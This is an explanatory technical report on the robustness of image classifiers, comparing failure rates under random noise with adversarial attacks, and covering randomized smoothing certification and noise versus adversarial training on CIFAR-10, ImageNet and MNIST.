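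Reliability engineers also use the half-space formula in reverse, as a shortcut. In the first-order reliability method, they find the nearest failure, at distance d, and take Φ(−d/σ) as the failure probability. For a classifier, this would mean running an attack to estimate the error rate in noise. The estimate would be accurate only if the boundary were nearly flat.

### Measures between the average and the worst case

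A failure probability gives every perturbation its natural weight, while an attack considers only the worst one. In 2021, Rice and colleagues proposed a family of measures between these extremes. As Robey and colleagues describe it, the score for an image is the q-norm of the loss over random perturbations:

( E[ L(x + δ, y)^q ] )^(1/q)

At q = 1, this is the average loss. As q grows, the largest losses count for more, and in the limit only the highest loss matters, ignoring any set of perturbations with probability zero.

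If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the score is μ^(1/q), where μ is the probability of failure. A failure probability of one in a million then gives a score of 0.000001 at q = 1, 0.001 at q = 2, 0.1 at q = 6 and 0.79 at q = 60. With a very large q, the average score over a test set is close to the share of images that have any errors.

Robey and colleagues object that q has no clear practical meaning, whereas ρ is the share of perturbations that are allowed to fail. The norm is also hard to compute. When q is large, almost all of it comes from rare perturbations with a high loss, so estimating it has the same problem as counting rare failures.

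Adversarial sparsity, which Olivier and Raj (2023), in *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, introduced, takes a different approach. It keeps the attack but restricts where it may search, and asks how large the search region must be before it contains an error. For an l∞ budget, the method works as follows:

1. Shift every input value by either +ε or −ε, choosing at random.
2. Put the input values in a random order, and let PGD change only the first m of them.
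3. Find the smallest m for which PGD succeeds, by repeatedly halving the range of possible values.
4. Repeat with other random shifts and orders, usually 100 in total, and average the results.

A higher sparsity means errors are harder to find. If the errors were randomly placed, doubling their number would lower the sparsity by about one. For an l2 budget, the attack may search only within a certain angle of a random direction, and sparsity is the average angle it needs to find an error.

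Olivier and Raj average only over images for which an error exists. These are some of their results on CIFAR-10, with an l∞ budget of 8/255:

| Network | Robust accuracy | Sparsity (input values) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 0% | 57 |
| The same, with JPEG compression of the input | 0% | 81 |
| The same, with smoothing of the input | 0% | 78 |
| ResNet-18 with adversarial training | 47.2% | 277 |
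| A much larger network with adversarial training | 65.8% | 202 |

Compression and smoothing are useless as measured by robust accuracy. Their higher sparsity suggests that they remove some adversarial examples, although neither increased sparsity for l2 attacks. Measuring sparsity could help a researcher decide which failed defence to develop further.

The last two rows show why sparsity is a poor way to rank strong models. The larger network resists attacks on more images but has the lower sparsity. Olivier and Raj suggest that better training first fixes the images with few adversarial examples, which then drop out of the average and leave only the harder ones. They recommend keeping robust accuracy as the main benchmark.

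It is also unclear how much information l2 sparsity adds beyond the distance to the nearest error. In high dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the shortest path to the boundary. If the boundary is flat and lies at distance d, the attack therefore needs an angle from the random direction whose sine is about d/ε. Sparsity then contains the same information as d, and adds to it only where the boundary is not flat. Measuring sparsity with 100 directions, ten halvings per direction and 20 PGD steps per halving also takes 20,000 gradient computations per image, about ten times as many steps as the gradient attacks in AutoAttack.

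### The answer depends on the noise

A failure probability means little without the distribution of the perturbations, and for most applications nobody knows this distribution. Researchers usually assume uniform or Gaussian noise for convenience. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, instead scored a model by its lowest probabilistic robustness over all distributions in a permitted set. To search for the worst distribution, they trained a small network to produce mixtures of Gaussian distributions that cause as many errors as possible within the budget.

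They tested four ordinary CIFAR-10 networks at an l∞ budget of 16/255. The figures are shares of the images that each network gets right without noise:

| Network | Uniform noise | Gaussian noise | Worst distribution found | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 97.2% | 95.3% | 76.3% | 0.0% |
| WideResNet-50 | 96.3% | 94.2% | 81.3% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 94.9% | 92.4% | 86.8% | 0.0% |
| VGG-16 | 93.4% | 89.1% | 74.5% | 0.0% |

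ResNet-18 ranks first of the four models under uniform noise but third under the worst distribution found. So the assumed distribution affects both the scores and which model looks safest.

Wang and colleagues present their score as a conservative estimate, but their search can miss the worst distribution, just as an attack can miss an error, and their results show that it did. A distribution that adapts to each image should be able to do at least as much damage as one that doesn't, yet ResNet-18 scored 84.2% with distributions that depended on the image and 73.3% with distributions that didn't. The figures in the table's fourth column are therefore upper bounds, like robust accuracy.

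Wang and colleagues' score also depends on which distributions are in the permitted set. They prove that the score always lies between adversarial robustness and the ordinary probabilistic score. If the set contains every distribution, the score equals adversarial robustness, because one of the distributions puts all its probability on a single adversarial example. Someone still has to decide which distributions are plausible. Zhao argues that they should reflect the conditions in which the system will operate, but says researchers still have no rigorous method for deriving them.

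The radius of the noise needs a justification too. Siedel and colleagues derive it from the data in a metric they call minimal separation corruption robustness (MSCR). They find the two closest images that belong to different classes and use half the distance between them as the radius. Noise of this size can never make images from two classes overlap, so in theory a classifier could get every noisy image right. On CIFAR-10, the smallest l∞ distance is 0.212, which gives a radius of 0.106, or 27/255. The score is the relative change in accuracy under uniform noise of this size:

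MSCR = (accuracy in noise − clean accuracy) / clean accuracy

Siedel and colleagues trained the same type of network with different amounts of noise:

| Largest noise in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy in noise of up to 0.106 | MSCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 91.7% | 59.3% | −35.4% |
| 0.05 | 90.4% | 83.8% | −7.3% |
| 0.07 | 88.6% | 88.3% | −0.4% |
| 0.15 | 82.0% | 84.2% | +2.7% |

MSCR can be positive because noise sometimes corrects a mistake. But the network with the highest MSCR gets fewer images right, both noisy and clean, than the one above it. MSCR is Laugros and colleagues' robustness score minus 1, so it is just as misleading when networks differ in clean accuracy.

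Nobody has to guess the radius, but it has little to do with the noise a camera will encounter. It also depends on a single pair of images, so one picture that appears twice with different labels would reduce it to zero. Siedel and colleagues found nothing special about the networks' behaviour at this radius, and recommend testing with the real corruptions if they are known.

### A small probability doesn't stop an attacker

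Webb and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may be unsuitable when there is an effective attacker. An attack could find errors even when they are so rare that splitting estimates their probability as zero.

In the half-space model, the distance to the nearest error grows very slowly as failures become rarer. Even if uniform noise within an l2 distance ε of a CIFAR-10 image causes an error only once in a million draws, an attacker can reach the nearest error by moving the image only about 0.086ε.

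Robey and colleagues regard another consequence of this geometry as an advantage. They studied a model with two Gaussian classes and asked how much accuracy a linear classifier must give up to resist all but a share ρ of the perturbations. For any ρ above zero, the loss of accuracy shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of input values, n, grows, but for ρ = 0 it doesn't shrink. In high dimensions, a classifier can therefore resist all but a small share of perturbations with almost no loss of accuracy, but only because its boundary hardly has to move.

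A network trained for probabilistic robustness shows the same gap in practice. On CIFAR-10, 88.6% of test images met the 1% threshold, more than with any other method tested, but the network's accuracy under PGD with the same budget was 0.7%.

An attacker who can only try random perturbations needs 1/μ attempts on average, where μ is the probability of failure. If μ is one in a million, that is a million attempts. This estimate stops being useful once the attacker can see the network's scores or gradients, or can transfer an attack from another network.

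## Does the error rate in noise predict the distance to an adversarial example?

Ford and colleagues used a network's error rate in noise to estimate the distance to the nearest error, and their estimates were roughly right. Sutton and colleagues found networks that mostly withstood noise ten times as large as a successful attack. Both results can be true of the same network, because the two groups used very different amounts of noise.

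### How large the noise has to be

In the half-space model, the error rate depends on how long the noise is compared with the distance to the nearest error:

| Length of noise ÷ distance to nearest error | Error rate, CIFAR-10 | Error rate, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 in 100 million | about 10⁻³²⁹ |
| 24 | 1% | below 10⁻⁵⁸ |
| 50 | 13% | about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 167 | 37% | 1% |

Sutton and colleagues tested noise only up to a ratio of 10. Ford and colleagues adjusted the noise for each image until the network misclassified 1% of the noisy copies. If the boundary is flat, that takes a ratio of 24 on CIFAR-10 and 167 on ImageNet, so Sutton and colleagues would see almost no mistakes and Ford and colleagues would see many, even with the same network and images.

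A noise test is informative only if the noise is strong enough to cause some mistakes in the copies tested. To have an even chance of seeing one mistake in 2,000 noisy copies, the noise must be about 16 times as long as the distance to the nearest error on CIFAR-10, and about 114 times as long on ImageNet. Noise this long can still change each value only slightly, because it is spread over thousands of values. For example, if the nearest error on CIFAR-10 is 0.23 away, noise 24 times as long has σ = 0.1, which makes a picture grainy but usually leaves it recognisable.

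### Missed errors or a curved boundary

The amount of noise doesn't fully resolve the dispute, because Sutton and colleagues' networks failed far more often than a flat boundary allows. This report's calculation applies the half-space formula to their CIFAR-10 experiment. Noise ten times as long as the distance d has σ = 10d/√3,072, so d/σ is 5.54 and the error rate is Φ(−5.54), or 1.5 in 100 million. With 2,000 noisy copies per image, about 0.003% of images should show at least one mistake, but 40% did in the experiment.

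One possible reason is that the attack, which searches along a single line, missed nearer errors. Sutton and colleagues say that the result is only an upper limit on the distance. If the true distance were 0.63 times the measured one for every image, a flat boundary would produce the observed 40%.

The results for weaker noise require some larger overestimates. A flat boundary fits all three CIFAR-10 results if the attack overstated the distance by a factor of at least 1.6 for about 40% of the images, at least 3.3 for about 2.6% and at least 8 for about 0.2%. The first overestimate is easy to believe for such a simple attack. On Ford and colleagues' panda, the measured distance fell by a factor of eight when PGD could target any wrong class.

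The attack tries only 256 distances along its line, about 0.02 apart, and this spacing could explain some of the largest overestimates. An image only 0.002 from the boundary, for example, gets a measured distance of at least 0.02. The spacing may matter most on ImageNet, where the boundary can be flat only if the attack overestimated the distance by a factor of at least 11 for the 2.5% of images on which ResNet-50 failed.

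The boundary may also bend toward the image, which would put more noisy copies on the wrong side. The published figures can't separate the two explanations. Repeating the experiment with a stronger attack could, because the attack should find much nearer errors if the boundary is flat and few if it is curved. For most of the CIFAR-10 images, it seems more likely that the original attack missed nearer errors, because a modest overestimate of the distance would be enough to explain the results.

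The formula also gives sensible answers for the two CIFAR-10 images Sutton and colleagues show in detail. At a ratio of 10, the model misclassified 0.2% of the noisy copies of an aeroplane and 4.15% of those of a cat. From these rates, the formula estimates that the nearest errors are at 0.52 and 0.31 times the distances the attack found. The error rates in noise therefore showed that errors were probably near, even though the model classified most noisy copies correctly.

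### How flat the boundary must be

Fawzi and colleagues worked out how much curvature the link between random and worst-case changes can tolerate. They measure curvature by the largest ball that fits against the boundary, on either side, without crossing it. A flat boundary has room for a ball of any size, while a sharp bend has room only for a small one. Let b be the radius of this ball at the most sharply curved point. When an attacker may search only a random m-dimensional subspace, which they call semi-random noise, their theorem for two classes requires

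b ≥ 5ζ · (n/m) · d

where ζ is a constant that is close to 1 when m is in the hundreds or more. The smallest successful change in the subspace is then about √(n/m) times d.

For an ordinary attack (m = n), the ball's radius need only be about five times the distance to the boundary. If m is a hundredth of n, the radius must be about 500 times the distance. For a single random direction (m = 1), ζ is over 1,000 for the theorem to hold with 80% probability, so on CIFAR-10 the radius must be about 17 million times the distance. The requirement is strict partly because the proof covers the worst case. The link may hold for much more curved boundaries, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

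Some strictness is unavoidable, because random noise moves an image a long way sideways before it reaches the boundary, and a slight bend adds up over that distance. A sphere of radius b departs from a flat plane by about t²/2b at a sideways distance t. With noise 24 times as long as d, the departure equals d when b is 288d. Three boundaries at the same distance from a CIFAR-10 image would then have very different error rates:

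| Shape of the boundary | Error rate in noise |
|---|---|
| bends toward the image in every direction | about 50% |
| flat | 1% |
| bends away in every direction | about 2 in a million |

A bend this gentle would not be visible in a picture of the area near the image. The formula can still work for curved boundaries if they bend toward the image in some directions and away in others, because the effects then largely cancel. Ford and colleagues measured fairly good agreement, which suggests that something like this cancellation happens in trained networks.

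Fawzi and colleagues drew two-dimensional slices of the boundary rather than measure its curvature in all directions, which is difficult with thousands of dimensions. In these slices, the boundary was nearly straight except where the regions of two wrong classes met. The curvature in one network's slices was low enough to satisfy their condition for subspaces with as few as a thousandth of the dimensions. Such a subspace is still much larger than a single random direction, so the slices support the theory but don't confirm it for ordinary noise.

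Their theory does show that an attacker needs little freedom in choosing how to change an image. In one demonstration, they allowed only changes built from the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" in various sizes and positions. This restricted the search to about 1/228 of the dimensions, but they still found an invisible change that made the network misclassify the picture.

Slices can also make a nearby flat boundary look far away, so a distant boundary in a slice isn't evidence against a flat one. Ford and colleagues drew a slice through a clean CIFAR-10 image and two errors from noise, and the boundary in it didn't come close to the image. A flat boundary would look the same, because errors from noise lie almost at right angles to the shortest path to the boundary, and a slice through two of them is therefore nearly perpendicular to that path. For the noise they used (σ = 0.05, error rate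 about 1.7%), a flat boundary 0.106 from the image would appear about 1.7 away in such a slice.

### A network that breaks the link

The clearest exception is the adversarially trained MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues. It resists small l∞ changes better than an ordinary network, but Ford and colleagues found that it does much worse in most kinds of random noise:

| Accuracy on MNIST | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
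|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.3 | 96.9% | 78.2% |
| Pepper noise, which overwrites random pixels | 81.4% | 27.5% |
| Gaussian noise in the 100 directions in which the digits vary most | 63.3% | 47.1% |
| Random warping | 89.5% | 93.2% |

This is probably because the network learned to apply a threshold to its input. Nearly every pixel in MNIST is close to black (0) or white (1), so a network can round each value to 0 or 1 without losing much information. If it rounds at 0.5, changing every pixel by 0.3 has almost no effect. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, however, pushes about 5% of the pixels past the threshold. About 37 of the 784 pixels then flip from black to white or the reverse, and the later layers receive an image full of specks.

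The boundary of such a network is nothing like a plane. It is far from the input when every pixel changes only a little, but much closer when a few pixels change a lot. An engineer who compared these two networks using only Gaussian noise would conclude that adversarial training had failed, although it had succeeded at the task it was designed for.

This trick is harder with photographs, because their pixels take many intermediate values. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that Ford and colleagues tested did better than the ordinary one both in noise and under attack. But it also departed the most from the half-space formula of the networks they examined, so the formula is least reliable for adversarially trained networks, the kind evaluators most want to test.

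### Noise that leans toward the attack

Rossolini asks how far from random a perturbation has to be before it starts to cause mistakes. An attack first finds a change δ, which has a size r and a direction v (a vector of length 1). Random perturbations of the same size then lean toward v by an adjustable amount. The directional perturbation risk is the share of them that cause an error:

risk = P[ f(x + Π(κv + z)) ≠ y ]

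Here z is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each value, and Π rescales the result to size r. The concentration parameter κ sets how strongly the noise is biased toward the attack. There is no bias when κ = 0, and when κ is very large every perturbation is almost identical to the attack.

The cosine of the angle between the noise and the attack is about κ/√(n + κ²), so a larger κ means the noise points closer to the attack. Rossolini uses κ* = n^(1/4) as a reference point that is still close to uniform noise. On ImageNet, κ* is about 20, and the noise is on average 87 degrees from the direction of the attack, compared with 90 degrees for uniform noise.

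Ordinary attacks look only for an error, with no preference for one that has many others around it. Rossolini therefore designed the directional noisy attack, which looks for broad regions of errors:

1. Begin with random noise within the budget, and average the gradients at ten noisy copies of the image.
2. Take a step that raises the loss, keeping the change within the budget.
3. Draw ten new perturbations that lean toward the current change, usually with κ = 100, and average the gradients there.
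4. Combine this average with the earlier gradients, take another step and return to step 3, for ten rounds in total.

A direction that works only at one exact point gains little from this averaging, while a direction surrounded by other errors gains a lot. Rossolini compared the attack with five others on 2,000 ImageNet images. These are the results for ResNet-50 at an l∞ budget of 4/255:

| Attack | Success rate | Risk at κ* | κ needed for a risk of 25% |
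|---|---|---|---|
| Directional noisy attack | 99.0% | 10.6% | 41 |
| FGSM (a single step) | 92.9% | 9.4% | 52 |
| FGSM with repeated steps and momentum | 99.9% | 7.9% | 54 |
| PGN (adds noise and seeks flat areas of the loss) | 100% | 6.1% | 67 |
| PGD, 5 steps | 99.9% | 2.6% | 153 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 100% | 1.5% | 244 |

The new attack succeeded on 99% of images, but only about 10% of perturbations near uniform noise succeeded. With 20 steps of PGD, the latter figure was about 1.5%. For ViT-B, a vision transformer, the rates were lower still, at 4.5% with the new attack and 0.9% with PGD. An attack's success rate therefore gives almost no indication of how a network will handle noise of the same size.

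The table also shows that a more successful attack can find less typical errors. FGSM has the lowest success rate of the six attacks but the second-highest risk. PGD's low risk partly reflects where it searches, since the other attacks found broader regions of errors in the same network. The measure therefore depends as much on the chosen direction as on the error set.

Comparing noise and attacks by their largest change also puts the noise at a disadvantage. For l∞ budgets, Rossolini rescales Gaussian noise until its largest value equals the budget. On an ImageNet image, that value is typically about 4.6 standard deviations, and most other values are far smaller. The noise therefore has only about a fifth of the l2 size that an attack can reach with the same budget. The same applies to the search with up to 700,000 random perturbations per image, a number Rossolini chose to reveal failures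 that occur with a probability of about one in a million.

The l2 results avoid this problem because the noise and the attack have the same length. At a budget of 1.0, the risk at κ* for ResNet-50 was 12.8% with the new attack and 5.3% with PGD. A flat boundary would also produce a low risk. If the boundary is a plane and the attack goes straight toward it, noise of size 1.0 at κ* moves the image only about 0.05 in that direction, so it usually causes errors only on images within 0.05 of the boundary. The risk with PGD reached 25% at κ = 68, where the noise is still about 80 degrees from the attack. Errors this far from the attack's direction are hard to describe as isolated, even though random search would almost never find them.

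On CIFAR-10 the gap was smaller. With an l2 budget of 1.0, the new attack had a risk of up to 43% at κ* on a ResNet-32, compared with 11% for PGD. CIFAR-10 images have fewer dimensions, which leaves fewer harmless directions, but the comparison between datasets isn't exact because κ* also gives a smaller angle between the noise and the attack on CIFAR-10, about 82 degrees.

Rossolini also checked whether the images most at risk from leaning noise are also most at risk from uniform noise. The two rankings agreed well when κ was small and diverged quickly as κ grew. At low κ, the high-risk images were mostly ones the network classified with little confidence. At κ = 50 and above, confidently classified images were often at risk too. Noise of the same size as an attack can therefore identify images very close to the boundary, but it gives little information about the rest. Measuring their distances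 requires the much larger noise that Ford and colleagues used.

### A classifier for which the link is guaranteed

For an ordinary network, the half-space formula gives an estimate that can be wrong. The same formula gives a guarantee for a classifier built by randomised smoothing, which takes a vote among an ordinary network's predictions on copies of the image with Gaussian noise added. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the exact result for l2 changes.

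The proof is short when there are two classes. Suppose the network assigns class A to a fraction p of the noisy copies of an image x, where p is more than one half, and an attacker then shifts x by δ.

1. The vote changes only if class A's share falls to one half or less around the new point x + δ.
2. Moving the centre of the noise makes some noisy images more likely and others less likely. The change depends only on how far a noisy image lies in the direction of δ, and images further in that direction gain more.
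3. The network gives the other class to a share 1 − p of the noisy images around x. The attacker gains most if these images are the ones furthest in the direction of δ. The worst possible error set is therefore a half-space, with a flat boundary at right angles to δ.
4. That boundary is σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. After the move, it is σΦ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖ away, and class A's share is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).
5. This share is above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than

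r = σΦ⁻¹(p)

No l2 change smaller than the certified radius r can alter the result of the vote.

If A is the right class, the network's error rate in noise is μ = 1 − p, and r = −σΦ⁻¹(μ), which is the half-space formula. For the original network, this formula gives the distance to the boundary only if the boundary is flat. For the smoothed classifier, a flat boundary is the worst case, so the true distance is at least r whatever the boundary's shape. If the original network is linear, the two classifiers make the same predictions, and r is the true distance to the boundary.

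With more than two classes, the radius is σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))/2, where p is the share of the most common class and q is the share of the second most common. In practice, Cohen and colleagues replace q with 1 − p, which is simpler and never overstates the radius.

Suppose σ = 0.25 and a classifier assigns the same class to 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies of an ImageNet picture. The true share could be slightly below 99%, so the calculation uses a lower limit of 98.9%, which holds with 99.9% confidence. Since Φ⁻¹(0.989) is 2.29, the certified radius is 0.25 × 2.29 = 0.57. The noise has a length of about 97, or 170 times the radius. If only 60% of the copies had received that class, the radius would have been 0.06.

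The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, so the original network may still have an error at a distance of 0.02 from the same picture. An attacker who reaches that error changes at most one vote, because the smoothed classifier takes a vote over many noisy images. Noise augmentation is important because a network that has never seen heavy noise will often vote for the wrong class.

Sutton and colleagues argue that defences based on random noise need a number of samples that grows exponentially with n. This is true if the total length of the noise stays fixed, because σ then shrinks as n grows. Smoothing fixes σ instead, and the number of samples it needs depends only on the ratio r/σ. A network can also tolerate more noise in larger pictures, because shrinking a picture from 224 to 56 pixels per side averages the noise in blocks of 16 pixels, which cuts σ to a quarter.

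Certifying a large radius requires many copies. Even if the classifier gives every copy the same label, the certified radius is at most about 2.5σ with 1,000 copies, 3.8σ with 100,000, and 4.8σ with ten million.

### What smoothing certifies and what it costs

Cohen and colleagues tested smoothed ResNet-50 networks on 500 ImageNet pictures, choosing the best σ for each radius:

| Certified l2 radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without an attack | Best σ |
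|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% | 1.00 |

More noise makes larger radii possible but lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures. The guarantee is also much weaker in the l∞ norm. An l2 radius of 0.57 on ImageNet guarantees the same prediction only if each value changes by no more than about 0.4 brightness levels out of 255, compared with the 4 levels that RobustBench uses.

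Later methods certify more pictures. Many use a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to remove the noise from each copy before an ordinary network classifies it. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) improved on a standard method of this kind by 9.9% at a radius of 2.0 on ImageNet, by fine-tuning the classifier on denoised images. But denoising can be very slow. In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) found that one such method took 52 minutes to certify a single ImageNet picture with 10,000 noisy copies. They trained one network to handle the noise and classify the picture in a single step. It raised certified accuracy on ImageNet by 5.3% on average compared with a standard diffusion-based method, and reduced computation by a factor of 85.

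Even without a diffusion model, certification took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds per ImageNet picture. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *RRISE* that certifying all 50,000 validation pictures at that speed would take over 1,500 hours on one graphics processor. They train a second network to predict the result of the vote from the clean picture, then compare its predictions with real votes on a separate set of pictures and subtract a safety margin. One run of the second network replaces classifying up to 10,000 noisy copies, and certified accuracy stays within 0.84 percentage points of real voting. The computation saved exceeds the computation used for training after about 100,000 pictures.

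This saving weakens the guarantee. The safety margin holds with high probability for pictures drawn at random from the same source as the calibration set, which excludes pictures an attacker has altered. The certificate also describes how the real vote behaves around the clean picture. If the second network answers in place of the vote, an attacker can target that network directly, and the proof doesn't rule out a change in its answer.

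*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces most of the sampling with a formula and certifies pictures almost ten times faster. Its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an l1 radius of 3.0 is 81.0%, compared with 29.2% for the best earlier method it lists. But the formula treats the network as linear near each picture, an assumption that Cohen and colleagues' proof had made unnecessary. The larger radii are only as reliable as that approximation.

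## Does training against one kind of perturbation protect against the other?

Adversarial training usually makes a network more robust to random noise as well, but training on noise gives little protection against strong attacks. The best evidence for this comes from the 229 models in *PRBench*, which cover 13 training methods. These are three of its results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Accuracy in uniform noise of up to 0.12 |
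|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0.0% | 47.07% |
| With uniform noise | 94.17% | 0.0% | 70.48% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.83% | 46.34% | 94.85% |

The noise in the last column changes each input value by up to 0.12, or about 31 brightness levels. The second and third networks trained on much smaller changes, of up to 8 levels (8/255). Noise training raised accuracy in noise by 23 points but left AutoAttack accuracy at zero. Adversarial training improved both, and it raised accuracy in noise far more than noise training did.

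The half-space model predicts this asymmetry. If training moves a flat boundary away from an image by a distance t, the length of the noise that the network can withstand at a 1% error rate increases by t√n/2.33. On CIFAR-10, this is about 24t, so a small gain in robustness to attacks comes with a much larger gain in robustness to noise. If training on noise instead increases the length of the noise that the network can withstand by 1, the nearest error moves only about 0.04 further away.

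### The price in clean accuracy

The noise scores count only images classified correctly without noise, a convention that favours the adversarially trained network, which gets 11 points fewer of the clean images right. Multiplying each score by clean accuracy gives the share of all test images that a network gets right both without noise and in a random noisy copy:

| Largest change in the noise | Ordinary | With uniform noise | Adversarial (PGD) |
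|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 92.6% | 93.3% | 83.5% |
| 0.08 | 72.3% | 85.6% | 82.1% |
| 0.10 | 58.5% | 77.5% | 81.0% |
| 0.12 | 44.6% | 66.4% | 79.5% |

By this count, noise training is better up to a radius of at least 0.08, and adversarial training is better only in heavier noise. The figures slightly understate accuracy in noise, because a model occasionally misclassifies a clean input but gets it right once noise is added.

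For the largest network in the benchmark, a pretrained vision transformer called ViT-L, adversarial training doesn't help even at the heaviest noise level, 0.12. Of the images it classifies correctly without noise, the share it still gets right with noise rises from 88.1% to 97.5%, but its clean accuracy falls from 98.5% to 87.9%. The share of all images it gets right both with and without noise therefore falls slightly, from 86.7% to 85.6%.

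Zhang and colleagues suggest that special methods to train for probabilistic robustness may be largely unnecessary in practice, because adversarial training already provides it. This is reasonable for a system that also faces attackers. For a camera that only has to cope with light noise, adversarial training would mean giving up about ten points of accuracy for protection it doesn't need. Noise training also took 3 seconds per pass through the training data, the same as ordinary training, while PGD training took 30.

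Even by their own convention, adversarial training doesn't always score higher. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photos, a ResNet-18 trained with Gaussian noise scored 97.8% in uniform noise of up to 0.12, and the PGD-trained one scored 97.6%. Their clean accuracies were 96.2% and 90.2%, respectively.

A hybrid method slightly reduces the loss of clean accuracy. It runs PGD from several starting points and trains on the adversarial example with the largest region of errors around it. On CIFAR-10, the resulting ResNet-18 had a clean accuracy of 86.4%, an AutoAttack accuracy of 44.0% and a score of 95.5% in the heaviest noise. But each pass through the data took 160 seconds.

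### Why earlier tests found that noise training helps

Ford and colleagues got a more favourable result from noise training, which moderately improved adversarial robustness, though by less than adversarial training did. The two results could differ because the studies used different attacks, budgets or amounts of training noise.

A stronger attack doesn't explain the difference between the two results. Ford and colleagues used 100 steps of PGD in their robustness tests, while ten steps were enough in *PRBench* to reduce the noise-trained network's accuracy to 0.28%.

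The budget probably explains part of the difference, because accuracy at 8/255 can stay near zero even if the errors have moved further away. Ford and colleagues also measured the distance to the nearest error that PGD could find, which can reveal smaller improvements. Both kinds of training increased this distance on average, but adversarial training had the larger effect. Noise training did more to increase the amount of noise the network could withstand.

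The amount of noise matters even more. Uniform noise of up to 8/255 has a standard deviation of only 0.018, while Ford and colleagues trained networks with Gaussian noise of up to σ = 0.1 or σ = 0.4. If the boundary is flat, noise with an l∞ limit of r typically moves an image toward it by r/√3. An attack with the same limit can move an image with n values by as much as r√n, which is √(3n) times as far, or 96 times for a CIFAR-10 image.

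Noise training at 8/255 is therefore very unlikely to stop an attack at 8/255. Even if the network misclassified only one noisy copy in a billion, the half-space formula would put the nearest error 0.11 away, and the attack can move the image by up to 1.74. Sutton and colleagues found that training with uniform noise of up to ±0.1 didn't reduce the share of vulnerable CIFAR-10 images. The explanation is similar, since they counted an image as vulnerable if any attack of l2 size up to 5 succeeded.

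Robey and colleagues proposed a method of training on random noise that draws 20 random perturbations of each image and concentrates on those with the highest loss. In *PRBench*, a ResNet-18 trained this way had an accuracy of 33.5% against 20 steps of PGD, but zero against another gradient attack that used a different loss. The PGD result is therefore probably due to gradient masking, especially since Robey and colleagues' own network had almost no accuracy under PGD.

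### A task on which noise training stops most attacks

Noise training can work very well when the attack is small compared with the noise and there is enough training data. Kindermans and Staats (2022) showed this in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, using a network that had to decide whether a curve in a picture crossed itself. A program could generate any number of correctly labelled pictures, so they could train a ResNet-34 on 66 million without repeating any.

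The network was 98.75% accurate on new pictures of 60 by 60 pixels. PGD perturbations with an l2 budget of 0.15, which are very hard to see, reduced its accuracy to 12.86%. After training with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.08, the network was 92.84% accurate under the same attack.

The size of this attack is only 1.9 times σ. In the half-space model, a picture has no error within a distance of 0.15 as long as the network gets fewer than 3% of its noisy copies wrong. Resisting this attack is much easier than resisting the one in *PRBench*, where the attack's push could be 96 times the standard deviation of the training noise.

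Kindermans and Staats give a different but compatible explanation. An attack on the pixels nearly always produces a picture that the program could not have drawn, so the network was not trained on anything like it. Noise training adds such pictures to the training data. They tested this by letting PGD change only the parameters from which the program draws the curve and recalculating the right answer after each change. The most effective of these attacks left accuracy at 94.8%, even without noise training.

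They also measured each picture's difficulty by how little the curve's parameters had to change before the right answer changed. The ordinary network's adversarial errors were no closer to that point of change than other pictures were, and many were obvious mistakes. After noise training, most of the remaining errors were on pictures where it was hard to see whether the curve crossed itself. Noise training therefore probably did more than hide the gradient, because an attack using a useless gradient would not be expected to succeed mainly on the difficult pictures.

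More data raised accuracy even without an attack. The network was 89.35% accurate with about 33,000 pictures and 97.95% accurate with two million. CIFAR-10 has just 50,000 training images, and Ford and colleagues' noise-trained networks did better on noisy versions of those images than on noisy test images. Adversarial training produces a similar gap. Under 20 steps of PGD, the adversarially trained ResNet-18 in *PRBench* was 74.5% accurate on training images and 49.5% on test images.

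More data may not be enough for large photographs. When Kindermans and Staats doubled the width and height of their pictures, noise training gave an accuracy of 96.50% against the attack of size 0.15. The larger pictures had four times as many pixels, so changing each pixel by as much as before doubled the attack's l2 size to 0.30. Accuracy against that attack was 88.52%, lower than for the small pictures. Kindermans and Staats don't expect the defence to keep working as images grow, and they point out that photographs often have ambiguous labels, which noise training cannot correct.

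### From random noise to fog and contrast loss

The effects of both kinds of training are much less consistent for other image damage. Ford and colleagues compared three versions of the same network on CIFAR-10-C. The figures are averages over five severities, except in the row for severe contrast loss:

| Image damage | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Noise training, σ up to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
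| Shot noise | 59.3% | 82.8% | 91.8% |
| Impulse noise | 53.3% | 68.8% | 81.5% |
| Frosted-glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% | 79.6% |
| Motion blur | 81.2% | 80.5% | 71.6% |
| Pixelation | 74.0% | 85.3% | 89.0% |
| JPEG compression | 77.2% | 85.4% | 90.0% |
| Brightness | 94.0% | 87.1% | 91.8% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | 71.5% |
| Contrast loss | 92.2% | 77.0% | 58.9% |
| Severe contrast loss only | 85.7% | 55.3% | 19.4% |
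| **All types** | 76.3% | 80.9% | 81.2% |

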